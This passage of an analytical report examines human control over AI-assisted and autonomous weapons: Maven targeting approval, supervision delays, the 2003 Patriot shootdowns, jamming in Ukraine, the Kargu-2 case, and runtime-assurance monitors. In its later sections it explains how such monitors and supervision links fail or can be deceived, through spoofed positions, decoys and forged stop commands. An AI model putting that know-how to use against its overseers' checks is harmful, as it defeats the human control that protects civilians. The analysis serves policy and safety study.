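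Maven supports decisions and does not fire weapons, so the commanders' approval was the main human safeguard at that stage. The reported speed does not show whether they reviewed strikes carefully. Much of the time Maven saves was probably once spent collecting and passing on information, and a commander who receives a complete file in five minutes may still study it for an hour. To show that commanders approved strikes automatically, or that the software caused a particular civilian death, an investigator would need to know which targets the software nominated, what the commander saw, how long the review took, and how often commanders refused.

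Workload is still a concern. Before 2026, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two groups handled similar numbers of targets, each target received about a hundredth of the staff time. Some of the people no longer involved had presumably copied coordinates between systems, but others may have been able to notice that a building had become a school.

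### What makes approval work better

The most useful improvement is to give the operator information that the software did not use. An operator who has an hour of earlier video or the route of an aid convoy can catch errors that cannot be seen in the software's image. This follows from Douer and Meyer's model, in which people contribute most when they have independent sources or are better than the software at some part of the task. It also agrees with a review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently.

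More time helps only if the operator can use it to learn something. In the simulated drone strikes, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, because the image no longer contained the symbol they needed. In the aircraft experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Combat is likely to be worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who must choose from a list of targets supplied by an accompanying drone and, in the rush, might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. This argument is plausible but not an experimental result. It suggests that commanders should limit how many proposed targets an operator receives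 in an hour.

Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see the software's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues' own results give some reason for doubt, because recording a judgement before the robot gave its opinion did not stop participants from abandoning it. People might be less willing to abandon a first judgement if they had to write down a reason for it instead of just clicking, but someone would have to test that.

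The evidence for training is mildly encouraging. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. In the larger experiment, people with a perfect practice score switched their answers after an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong. Both results suggest that operators should learn to identify targets without the software, as well as learn about AI. However, neither experiment assigned training at random, and officers under fire may respond differently from cadets answering a survey for a small amount of course credit.

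Participants in these experiments faced no penalty for disagreeing with the machine. A soldier may have to explain each refusal to a superior who wants more strikes, and may expect no questions about an approval. Like Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, Douer and Meyer warn against scapegoating operators who lack real authority. Operators need to be able to refuse without penalty, and a refusal must actually stop the strike. The experiments do not show how much difference these conditions make, but without them the other improvements would do little good, since an operator who recognises a civilian truck would still have to approve the attack.

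Interfaces can also show how uncertain the software is. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. But the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was correct, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were right to take testing seriously, but doing so made them more susceptible than the civilians to a misleading claim about it. A confidence score on a targeting screen could mislead an operator in the same way if engineers measured it in clear weather and the operator is looking through dust.

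A warning that appears when conditions change may therefore be more useful than a fixed score. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose reliability could change with the weather. The system monitored how people relied on the drone and displayed a simple cue when they seemed to trust it too much, which helped them adjust their trust. However, such a system depends on an independent estimate of the software's current reliability. An enemy using decoys will try to falsify that estimate, a problem that did not arise in the pothole task.

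## Supervision, termination and lost communications

An operator can supervise a weapon and stop it if necessary, instead of approving each strike. This is faster and needs fewer people, but it works only if the operator notices a problem and can act before the weapon strikes.

### Three conditions for supervision

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which grew out of a meeting with robotics experts, sets three conditions for effective supervision:

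- the operator is continuously aware of the situation;
- the operator has enough time to intervene; and
- the operator has a working means to intervene, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls.

All three conditions must hold at once. An operator who can see an attack perfectly still cannot stop it without a way to send a command. The ICRC treats the conditions as a minimum and warns that supervision can fail even when a system meets them, because of automation bias or because operators shift moral responsibility to the machine.

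Supervision also requires the operator to judge, some seconds ahead, what the weapon and the people near its target will do, which is possible only in fairly predictable surroundings. Engineers often use supervision for robots in space and in the deep sea, where signals take too long for direct steering, but civilians rarely appear unexpectedly in those places.

### A time budget

Suppose that an armed drone selects a vehicle and will strike it eight seconds later. Its signal takes one second to reach the operator, who needs three seconds to notice that the vehicle is a bus and five to decide to stop the attack. The command takes another second to reach the drone. The stop therefore arrives after

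1 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 10 seconds,

which is two seconds too late. The operator was aware of the situation and had a working link, but didn't have enough time.

A better radio would not solve the problem, because even with no delay the stop command would take eight seconds and arrive at the moment of the strike. A designer could instead make the drone wait another five seconds after each alert, which would give the operator 13 seconds in all. The ICRC suggests a safeguard of this kind, which would always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before an attack.

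How much a delay matters depends on the target. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds, and a guided missile can still follow it. A missile flying towards a ship at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, and the crew may not be able to spare that distance.

A longer wait also does not help with events just before impact. A stop takes ten seconds, so the operator cannot prevent a strike in response to something that first becomes visible in the last ten seconds. A bus moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 110 metres in that time. Ten seconds before the strike, the operator would therefore need to know that no such vehicle was within 110 metres of the danger area or on its way there.

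Stopping a machine suddenly can be dangerous too. In 2009, the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. A weapon's operator may face a similar problem, because a missile diverted from its target will still come down somewhere else.

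### One operator with many weapons

An operator has much less time to stop each strike when supervising several weapons. Suppose that each drone selects a target once every two minutes on average, at random times, and that each alert occupies the operator for eight seconds. The operator handles alerts in the order they arrive. The drones wait 13 seconds before striking, so a stop comes too late if an alert spends more than three seconds in the queue.

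If s is the time needed for each alert and ρ is the share of the operator's time that alerts take up, standard queueing theory gives the average wait as

ρs / 2(1 − ρ).

| Drones | Operator's time taken up | Average wait | Stops that would come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.3 seconds | 4% |
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 seconds | 30% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 seconds | 73% |
| 15 | 100% | grows without limit | nearly all |

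With six drones, the operator is idle more than half the time but would still be too late to prevent about three in ten of the strikes that should be stopped. Alerts sometimes come close together, and the operator's idle time at other moments doesn't help then. Skipping expired alerts would shorten the queue but leave the corresponding strikes unchecked.

The invented times are probably optimistic, since they are for an operator who never tires and can understand a new scene in eight seconds. A single command that halts every drone would avoid the queue and would help if the operator suspected a fault common to all of them, but it would also stop every lawful attack in progress.

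Having too little to do is a different problem. After Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, the general who ran the US Army's air-defence centre wrote to the laboratory of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot system for more than 35 years. The general asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

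### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft and killed three people.

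The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

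The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. Their equipment sent the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft but received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

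The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction, but this may include time before the decision and the interceptor's flight. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

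The crew could not easily check the classification against other information. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery worked in isolation, not that the weapon selected targets by itself. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended avoiding such isolated units and operating Patriot manually.

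The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot unit shot down near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays US Central Command's official summary. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the aircraft's track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

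Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

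The two accounts differ on whether the radars misread the aircraft itself and whether anyone meant to fire. A short public summary may have turned an order to get ready into an order to launch, but the published accounts do not settle this or state how long the crew had. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and blamed hindsight bias, and Central Command announced that nobody would face disciplinary action.

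The ICRC mentions air-defence accidents in which weapons shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 fits that description, but the Tornado case does not, because the air-defence crew decided to fire. They could have held fire, but did not know enough to see why they should. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the officer in that case did not understand that only the standby setting was preventing a launch.

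### What the Patriot cases are worth as evidence

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong, an error rate of 18%, which the Army considered unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The two rates differ so much because real targets were rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, calculated that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. A low rate of false alarms could therefore still produce a large share of wrong engagements, as in the truck mission over 200 square kilometres.

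The cases show that supervision can fail, but not how often. Investigators study shootdowns much more closely than the occasions when an operator noticed a false track and held fire, so these reports can't be used to calculate how many errors the crews caught. The victims were military aircrew, not civilians, but the cases are relevant to indiscriminate killing because a mistaken identification could just as easily have involved an airliner.

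Engineers and commanders had known for years that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown this, but the information did not reach the crews' training. An Army board found that crews had practised routine drills instead of judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for people trained to such a limited standard. The operators were therefore less at fault than those who had given them a supervisory job without preparing them for it.

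The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley, however, thinks that people are very poor at staying vigilant for long periods, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to ask them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much.

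Tighter control can prevent a weapon from responding in time. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this procedure, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. This had no consequences because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to intercept.

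### Errors that repeat

Scharre argues that a supervisor is useful mainly for limiting the damage after a failure. The supervisor may not prevent the first wrong strike, but can stop the weapon from making another. Without a supervisor, a faulty weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre calls the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it its "damage potential", which depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes.

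Suppose a drone with 12 missiles mistakes delivery vans for rocket launchers and attacks one every two minutes. An operator who doesn't prevent the first strike but recognizes the mistake within a minute can stop the drone before the second. If the drone has no link to an operator, it will make 12 wrong strikes in less than half an hour, and ten drones running the same software may make 120.

The last step matters because a software error can appear in every copy of a weapon at once, whereas soldiers make different mistakes at different times. Scharre cites a retired general's account of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line. Testers knew about the line but had not found out how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre concludes that commanders have to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type in use at the same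 time could do.

The argument is strongest for weapons that carry a lot of ammunition. A Harpy destroys itself in its first attack, so it can make only one mistake, although many Harpies with the same flaw could each make one. A recoverable drone with the same sensor and software could repeat the mistake. This is a good reason to set a limit before launch on how many engagements a weapon can carry out, especially if it may lose its link.

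People can repeat errors too. If headquarters wrongly tells ten crews that delivery vans are carrying rockets, all ten may attack them. An advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a flaw can correct every copy with one update. But someone has to discover the flaw first, and in combat that may happen only after people have died.

### Why adding a person may not prevent accidents

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons.

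The argument relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the operators do not know about. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have no slack between them, so a fault in one quickly spreads to others. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems with both properties, however careful their operators were. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings contradicted their idea of how the plant worked.

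Adding a supervisor does not remove these hidden interactions and may create new ones. UNIDIR argues that handing a task to a machine changes the person's job and may make it harder, because the operator now has to work out what the machine is doing before correcting it. Designers often assume that everything else will stay the same. Surprises are most likely when the machine acts without direct instructions, gives little feedback, and behaves in ways its operator does not fully understand.

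If Hawley's account is correct, the F/A-18 incident is a good example. Commanders added a safeguard by putting the launchers on standby. The officer did not know or had forgotten how standby interacted with the automatic mode, and an order to prepare the launchers caused them to fire.

The opposing high reliability theory holds that good organization can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few accidents because their staff train constantly and expect things to go wrong. UNIDIR doubts that this would apply to weapons that operate largely without people. Safety also competes with other aims in war. A commander planning a surprise attack may prefer radio silence to a link that lets an operator monitor the weapon.

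UNIDIR's conclusion rests on comparisons with nuclear plants, spacecraft and aviation, not on trials with autonomous weapons. It is still well supported as a warning against relying on a supervisor alone. Supervisors may be useful, however, because an operator who cannot prevent an accident may be able to cut it short.

### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Human supervision depends on a communications link, which an enemy can attack. In a set of slides on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) gives only two reasons for taking people out of the loop, speed and loss of communications. If a drone cannot attack without its operator, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, so its makers have good reason to let it finish the attack alone. Stronger jamming therefore makes autonomy more useful and also harder to supervise.

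In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals of small attack drones, often in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the operator selects a vehicle on the video and the software locks on to it. The drone then follows the vehicle for the last few hundred metres, even if the video cuts out. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

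The estimate explains why armed forces want the technology, but it doesn't show that the drones discriminate well. A successful attack here means that the drone reached a target the operator had already chosen. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined above, because a person selected the particular vehicle. It still weakens control, because if the link is down nobody can call off the attack in the last seconds, just as nobody can call back an artillery shell.

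Ukraine's security service described a similar arrangement after its attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. It said that some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes with the help of artificial intelligence, and detonated when they reached their designated targets. Outsiders cannot confirm how much the software did. But the targets were large military aircraft at known bases, so losing the link was much less dangerous than it would be above a road with mixed traffic.

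A drone that looks for a new target after losing its link would be an autonomous weapon. The ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade could be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. InfoCom relayed 2026 reports of Russian and Ukrainian tests with autonomous fleets. These reports suggest that both countries are working on this step, but tests do not show how often drones select their own targets in combat.

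Jamming creates strong pressure for autonomy, but militaries can also respond to it by controlling drones through a cable. Russian and Ukrainian forces fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, and a jammer cannot interrupt its signal. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the operator keeps a live picture and can steer until impact.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

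The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people concerns Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported on fighting in 2020 between the government in Tripoli and Khalifa Haftar's forces. It wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, had pursued Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to their operators, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

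The report describes how the weapons were programmed, but does not identify a strike that a Kargu-2 carried out in autonomous mode or anyone who died in one. It therefore does not establish the conclusion many newspapers drew, that a robot had killed people by its own decision for the first time. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

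Neither account is conclusive, because the panel published little evidence for its description of the software and STM had a commercial reason to deny it. Wreckage could show that someone had used a Kargu-2, but only the software settings or a flight record could show whether a person had chosen the target. The case is therefore good evidence that such drones were present on a battlefield, but little can be learned from it about how well an autonomous one distinguishes between people.

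### What a weapon should do when the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses contact. It can return, destroy itself, circle until the link comes back, or continue its attack. Each choice has drawbacks, and an enemy who knows which one the designers chose can exploit it.

| Response | Main advantage | Main cost | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
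| Return | Ends the attack and saves the weapon | Fails if jamming also disrupts navigation | Jam the link to send weapons home, or follow them to the launch site |
| Self-destruct | Ends the attack for good | Loses the weapon and may harm people below | Use a cheap jammer to destroy expensive weapons |
| Loiter | Allows the attack to resume | Uses up fuel while the situation changes | Keep jamming until the fuel runs out, or shoot the weapon down |
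| Continue | Keeps the weapon useful under jamming | Nobody can stop an attack that has become unlawful | Lure the weapon with decoys while nobody can correct it |

Returning is the least harmful option if navigation works, but a munition that cannot navigate may come down anywhere. Self-destruction is safer over the sea than over a town. The ICRC similarly notes that even an emergency stop can do harm if a self-driving car brakes suddenly on a busy motorway. Loitering only postpones the decision, because a weapon that runs low on fuel must still take one of the other three options.

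A weapon can attack until it receives an order to stop, or attack only while it keeps receiving permission. If an enemy jams the link, the operator cannot stop a weapon that follows the first rule, while a weapon that follows the second will not attack. The second rule is much safer for civilians and comes closer to China's demand that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But armed forces facing heavy jamming may reject it because it gives the enemy a simple defence.

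An enemy might also send a false stop command. Scharre notes that in 2015 two hackers took remote control of the steering, brakes and transmission of a car on the road, so a channel that lets the owner intervene can let others in as well. Encryption can make a command hard to forge, but an enemy can still jam it. A force that fears forgery might leave out the stop command altogether. In most attacks that would be a poor choice, because a false stop usually just makes the mission fail, while civilians can die if the weapon cannot be stopped. For a ship's defensive gun, a false stop could lead to the ship being sunk, but the crew is on board and can use a physical switch instead of a radio link.

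No single response to lost communications suits every mission, and the best one can change during a flight. A munition might return if it loses contact over farmland, but continue if it is already diving at a warship that the operator has confirmed. If the weapon can continue after losing contact, however, the commander cannot count on supervision when judging whether the attack is lawful. The limits set before launch must be strict enough for a weapon that nobody can stop, because the enemy can cut communications at any time.

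## Engineering a weapon that stays within its bounds

A weapon that can lose its communications link at any moment has to stay within its commander's limits on its own. Engineers have good methods for keeping a machine within some limits, such as the edge of a search area. They have no comparable method for enforcing a rule like "do not attack civilians", because nobody has defined that rule in terms a machine can measure.

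### Controllability in control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has an exact definition of controllability. It describes a machine by its state, a list of numbers such as position and velocity. In a linear system, the state x changes over time according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here u is the input, such as an operator's steering command. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input changes it. The system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman showed around 1960 that this is true exactly when the matrix

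[B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, where n is the number of variables in the state. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the columns point. B gives the direction in which the input pushes the state immediately, and the later columns give directions that the input reaches indirectly, through the system's own motion.

Consider a vehicle that moves along a line, with an engine that can push it forwards or backwards. Its state consists of position and velocity, so n = 2. Velocity changes the position and thrust changes the velocity, which gives (with semicolons between rows)

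A = [0 1; 0 0], B = [0; 1], AB = [1; 0]

B and AB point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the vehicle is controllable. The engine can change the position only indirectly, by first changing the velocity.

If the commands come by radio and an enemy jams the link, the operator's input has no effect, so B is zero, every column is zero and the rank is 0. In this model, the vehicle keeps moving at whatever velocity it had. If an operator supervises two such vehicles and loses the link to one of them, n is 4 and the rank is 2, because the operator can still steer one vehicle anywhere but has no control over the other.

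The vehicle's own computer can still work the engine, however, so the rank for the computer's commands remains 2. A weapon can therefore be fully controllable by its software even if its operator cannot control it at all, so people who call for "controllable" weapons have to specify whose commands they mean.

Even with a perfect link, the test shows only whether an intervention could have any effect, which leaves out most of what matters in an attack. It does not cover whether the operator knows the state, a separate property that control theorists call observability. It also assumes that the engine can push as hard as necessary and that the operator can react in time. Nor does it determine whether an attack is lawful. An operator who can steer a missile to any point can steer it into a civilian bus, and armies can lawfully use artillery shells, which have rank 0 once they leave the gun.

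### Limits that a machine can enforce

Software can enforce a limit reliably if the limit concerns something the machine can measure about itself. A drone can compare its position with a map, and a timer can disarm its warhead after two hours. An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift that cannot move while its doors are open. On a munition, an interlock could keep the warhead from arming near the launch site or without a valid position. Developers can also freeze the software after testing, so that the weapon runs the program they tested.

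Staying inside a boundary is harder than it sounds, because a machine can be inside it and already certain to leave. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule at the moment from the smaller set of safe states, from which the machine can go on obeying the rule indefinitely. If a vehicle moves towards a boundary at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it is safe only if its distance d from the boundary satisfies

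d ≥ v² / 2a

A rotor drone that flies at 30 metres a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 900 / 10 = 90 metres to stop. If it is flying at that speed straight towards the edge of its area and is 80 metres away, it will cross the edge whatever its computer does.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses this distinction to keep a complicated machine within bounds. A simple, verified monitor watches the complex controller that normally runs the machine, and takes over when that controller is about to leave the safe states. For the drone, one cycle could run as follows:

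1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as flying straight on.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone will be if it obeys that command until the next check.
3. The monitor works out whether the drone could still stop inside the boundary from there, using a backup manoeuvre that engineers have verified, in this case full braking.
4. If it could, the drone obeys the command. If not, a switch ignores the command and starts the backup manoeuvre.
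5. The backup keeps control until a release condition allows the main controller to resume.

Suppose the drone starts 100 metres from the boundary and the monitor checks ten times a second, so the drone covers three metres between checks. The monitor allows it to fly on to 97, 94 and 91 metres. The next step would take it to 88 metres, which is less than the 90 it needs to stop, so the monitor triggers full braking and the drone stops about one metre inside the boundary.

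The main advantage is that nobody has to understand the neural network. The proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup manoeuvre, and it holds whatever the main controller proposes, so engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller. An aircraft that cannot hover can use a circular holding pattern as its backup. If a machine is too complicated for engineers to calculate all its safe states in advance, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight, although the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

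The method has already saved lives. In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to pull up. During the third call, the F-16's ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The automatic system succeeded where human supervision had failed, because the instructor understood the danger but could act only through an unconscious pilot.

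The designers of that system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions because they needed pilots to leave it on. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. A monitor on a weapon would face the same problem, because a force that loses several lawful attacks to false alarms may disable it. If a commander can switch the monitor off, the guarantee is lost.

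The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the machine. If a heavier warhead means the drone can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres to stop and will cross the boundary by more than 20 metres. Engineers can allow for this with a buffer, which reduces the usable area. Two limits may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that crosses its geographic boundary to avoid hitting the ground, because it deals with the more urgent danger first. A weapon that did the same could fly over a town that the commander had excluded.

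For many attacks, holding fire is an obvious backup that requires no difficult manoeuvre. But it is unsuitable for a ship's gun facing an approaching missile, and impossible once a drone has released an unguided bomb.

### Why a monitor cannot check for "civilian" or "proportionate"

A monitor needs a formula that turns the machine's measurements into a number that is positive when the machine obeys the rule and negative when it does not. If the rule is to stay inside a boundary, the number is the distance left to the edge. A monitor for the rule against attacking civilians would need a formula that determines a person's legal status from images and radio signals. No such formula exists, because that status depends on what the person is doing and why.

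Devitt recounts an episode from Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan. A young girl herding goats circled his team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, though a weapon programmed to kill lawful targets might have. A programmer could add an exception for children, but would have to anticipate the case and give the weapon a reliable way to recognise a child.

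A programmer could write the proportionality rule as L ≤ kM, where L is the expected harm to civilians, M is the expected military advantage, and k is the harm that each unit of advantage can justify. But states have not agreed on a unit for M or a value for k. The military advantage of destroying a bridge, for example, also depends on the commander's plans, which may change while the weapon is in the air.

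Engineers can substitute a rule that a machine can check, such as "hold fire if the detector reports anyone within 50 metres". The monitor can then guarantee that the weapon never fires while the detector reports someone in that range, but it can't guarantee that no one is there. Suppose the detector misses each person 10% of the time and three farm workers are near the target. If the misses are independent, it overlooks all three in only one attack in a thousand. But if the workers are resting under the same tree, the misses may not be independent, and it may overlook all three more often. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks that they built the right system. A weapon that always obeys the substitute rule can pass verification and still fire on people the detector missed.

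Rules about evidence are more promising. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, only the image recognition is left, and Devitt thinks the drone may then have to withdraw. A monitor could enforce such a rule because it can count sources without having to identify civilians, but it could not detect whether two sources had repeated the same mistake.

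Software can learn from examples to recognise things that nobody has defined, such as faces, and soldiers have no formula for "civilian" either. A machine therefore probably doesn't need a formal definition to distinguish between targets, but without one, engineers can't guarantee that the weapon will stay within its bounds. If the only account of "military truck" is the one the network has learned, the monitor has nothing independent to check the network against. Engineers can then only measure how often the network is right in conditions like those of their tests.

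### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

Those measurements may not hold elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In its second, less obvious example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe, adjusting it after each mistake there. The weapon gradually gets better in Europe and worse in the tropics, even though its training included the tropics. The developers may not notice, because they test it only where it is improving.

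These scenarios are hypothetical, but the weakness behind them is well known in civilian software. A designer can respond by making the weapon hold fire when its readings are unlike anything in its training data. This works if the desert produces unfamiliar readings, but not if a tractor there produces readings typical of an armoured vehicle.

An enemy can create such errors deliberately. Commercial aviation requires protection against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Setting a limit on probability works for cracks and short circuits because nobody causes them on purpose. But an enemy who finds a paint pattern that confuses a weapon can use it on every vehicle the next day.

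Deception can also defeat a limit that engineers have proved a drone will respect. If false satellite signals shift the drone's apparent position by one metre a second, after ten minutes it will be 600 metres from where it seems to be. A check that rejects sudden jumps would not catch such a gradual shift, and the monitor that enforces the limit would work as designed but keep the drone inside the wrong area. Comparing the signals with an independent sensor, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, would help, but the enemy may be able to deceive that sensor too.

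Devitt discusses a tank commander who is aiming at a military building. A data feed that has always been reliable shows civilians in front of the building, so she holds fire. An enemy has taken over the feed and invented those civilians, but by coincidence some real ones are walking past. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she is right only by luck. If the enemy had instead sent a picture of an empty street, perhaps to provoke an atrocity, she would have trusted the feed and killed the real civilians. The feed's good record cannot rule this out, because it dates from before the enemy interfered.

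### Learning after deployment

If a weapon keeps learning during use, its test results may no longer apply, even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a military deploys 100 identical munitions that return to base when they find no target, and each adjusts its target recognition after every flight. After a month, they may be running 100 different programs, none of them tested. Some may have improved, but the commander cannot know which.

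Runtime assurance handles part of this problem well. Its proof does not depend on the main controller, so a drone can learn to fly more efficiently while the monitor keeps it inside its area. But no monitor can do the same for target recognition, so the obvious precaution is to freeze that part of the software.

A weapon with frozen software will be fooled by the same decoy every time. Instead of letting it learn in flight, engineers can collect recordings from the field, retrain the software at a base, test it again and send out an update. This takes longer, but the commander still knows which version the weapon is using.

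Frozen software can also become less accurate when its surroundings change. The enemy may start moving supplies in civilian vans, or snow may cover roads that were brown during the tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list this gradual loss of performance, or drift, among the main differences between modern AI weapons and older automatic ones. A ban on learning after launch would remove one cause of untested behaviour but would not prevent drift, so test results need an expiry date even when the software is unchanged.

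### What proofs about neural networks cover

Mathematicians can prove some things about a neural network itself, without relying on a monitor. A typical proof shows that small changes to one image cannot change the network's answer. A simple program illustrates the idea. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and answers "tank" if the total is positive and "tractor" if it is negative.

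Suppose an image of a tank gives a total of 0.6, and the sizes of all the weights add up to 40. If every pixel changes by at most 0.01, the total can change by at most 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The total therefore stays positive, so no such change can turn "tank" into "tractor". If the pixels can change by up to 0.02, the total could fall by 0.8, and the proof fails. For a network with many layers, a computer can calculate similar bounds one layer at a time. The bounds usually become looser with each layer, so a network may be robust even though nobody can prove it.

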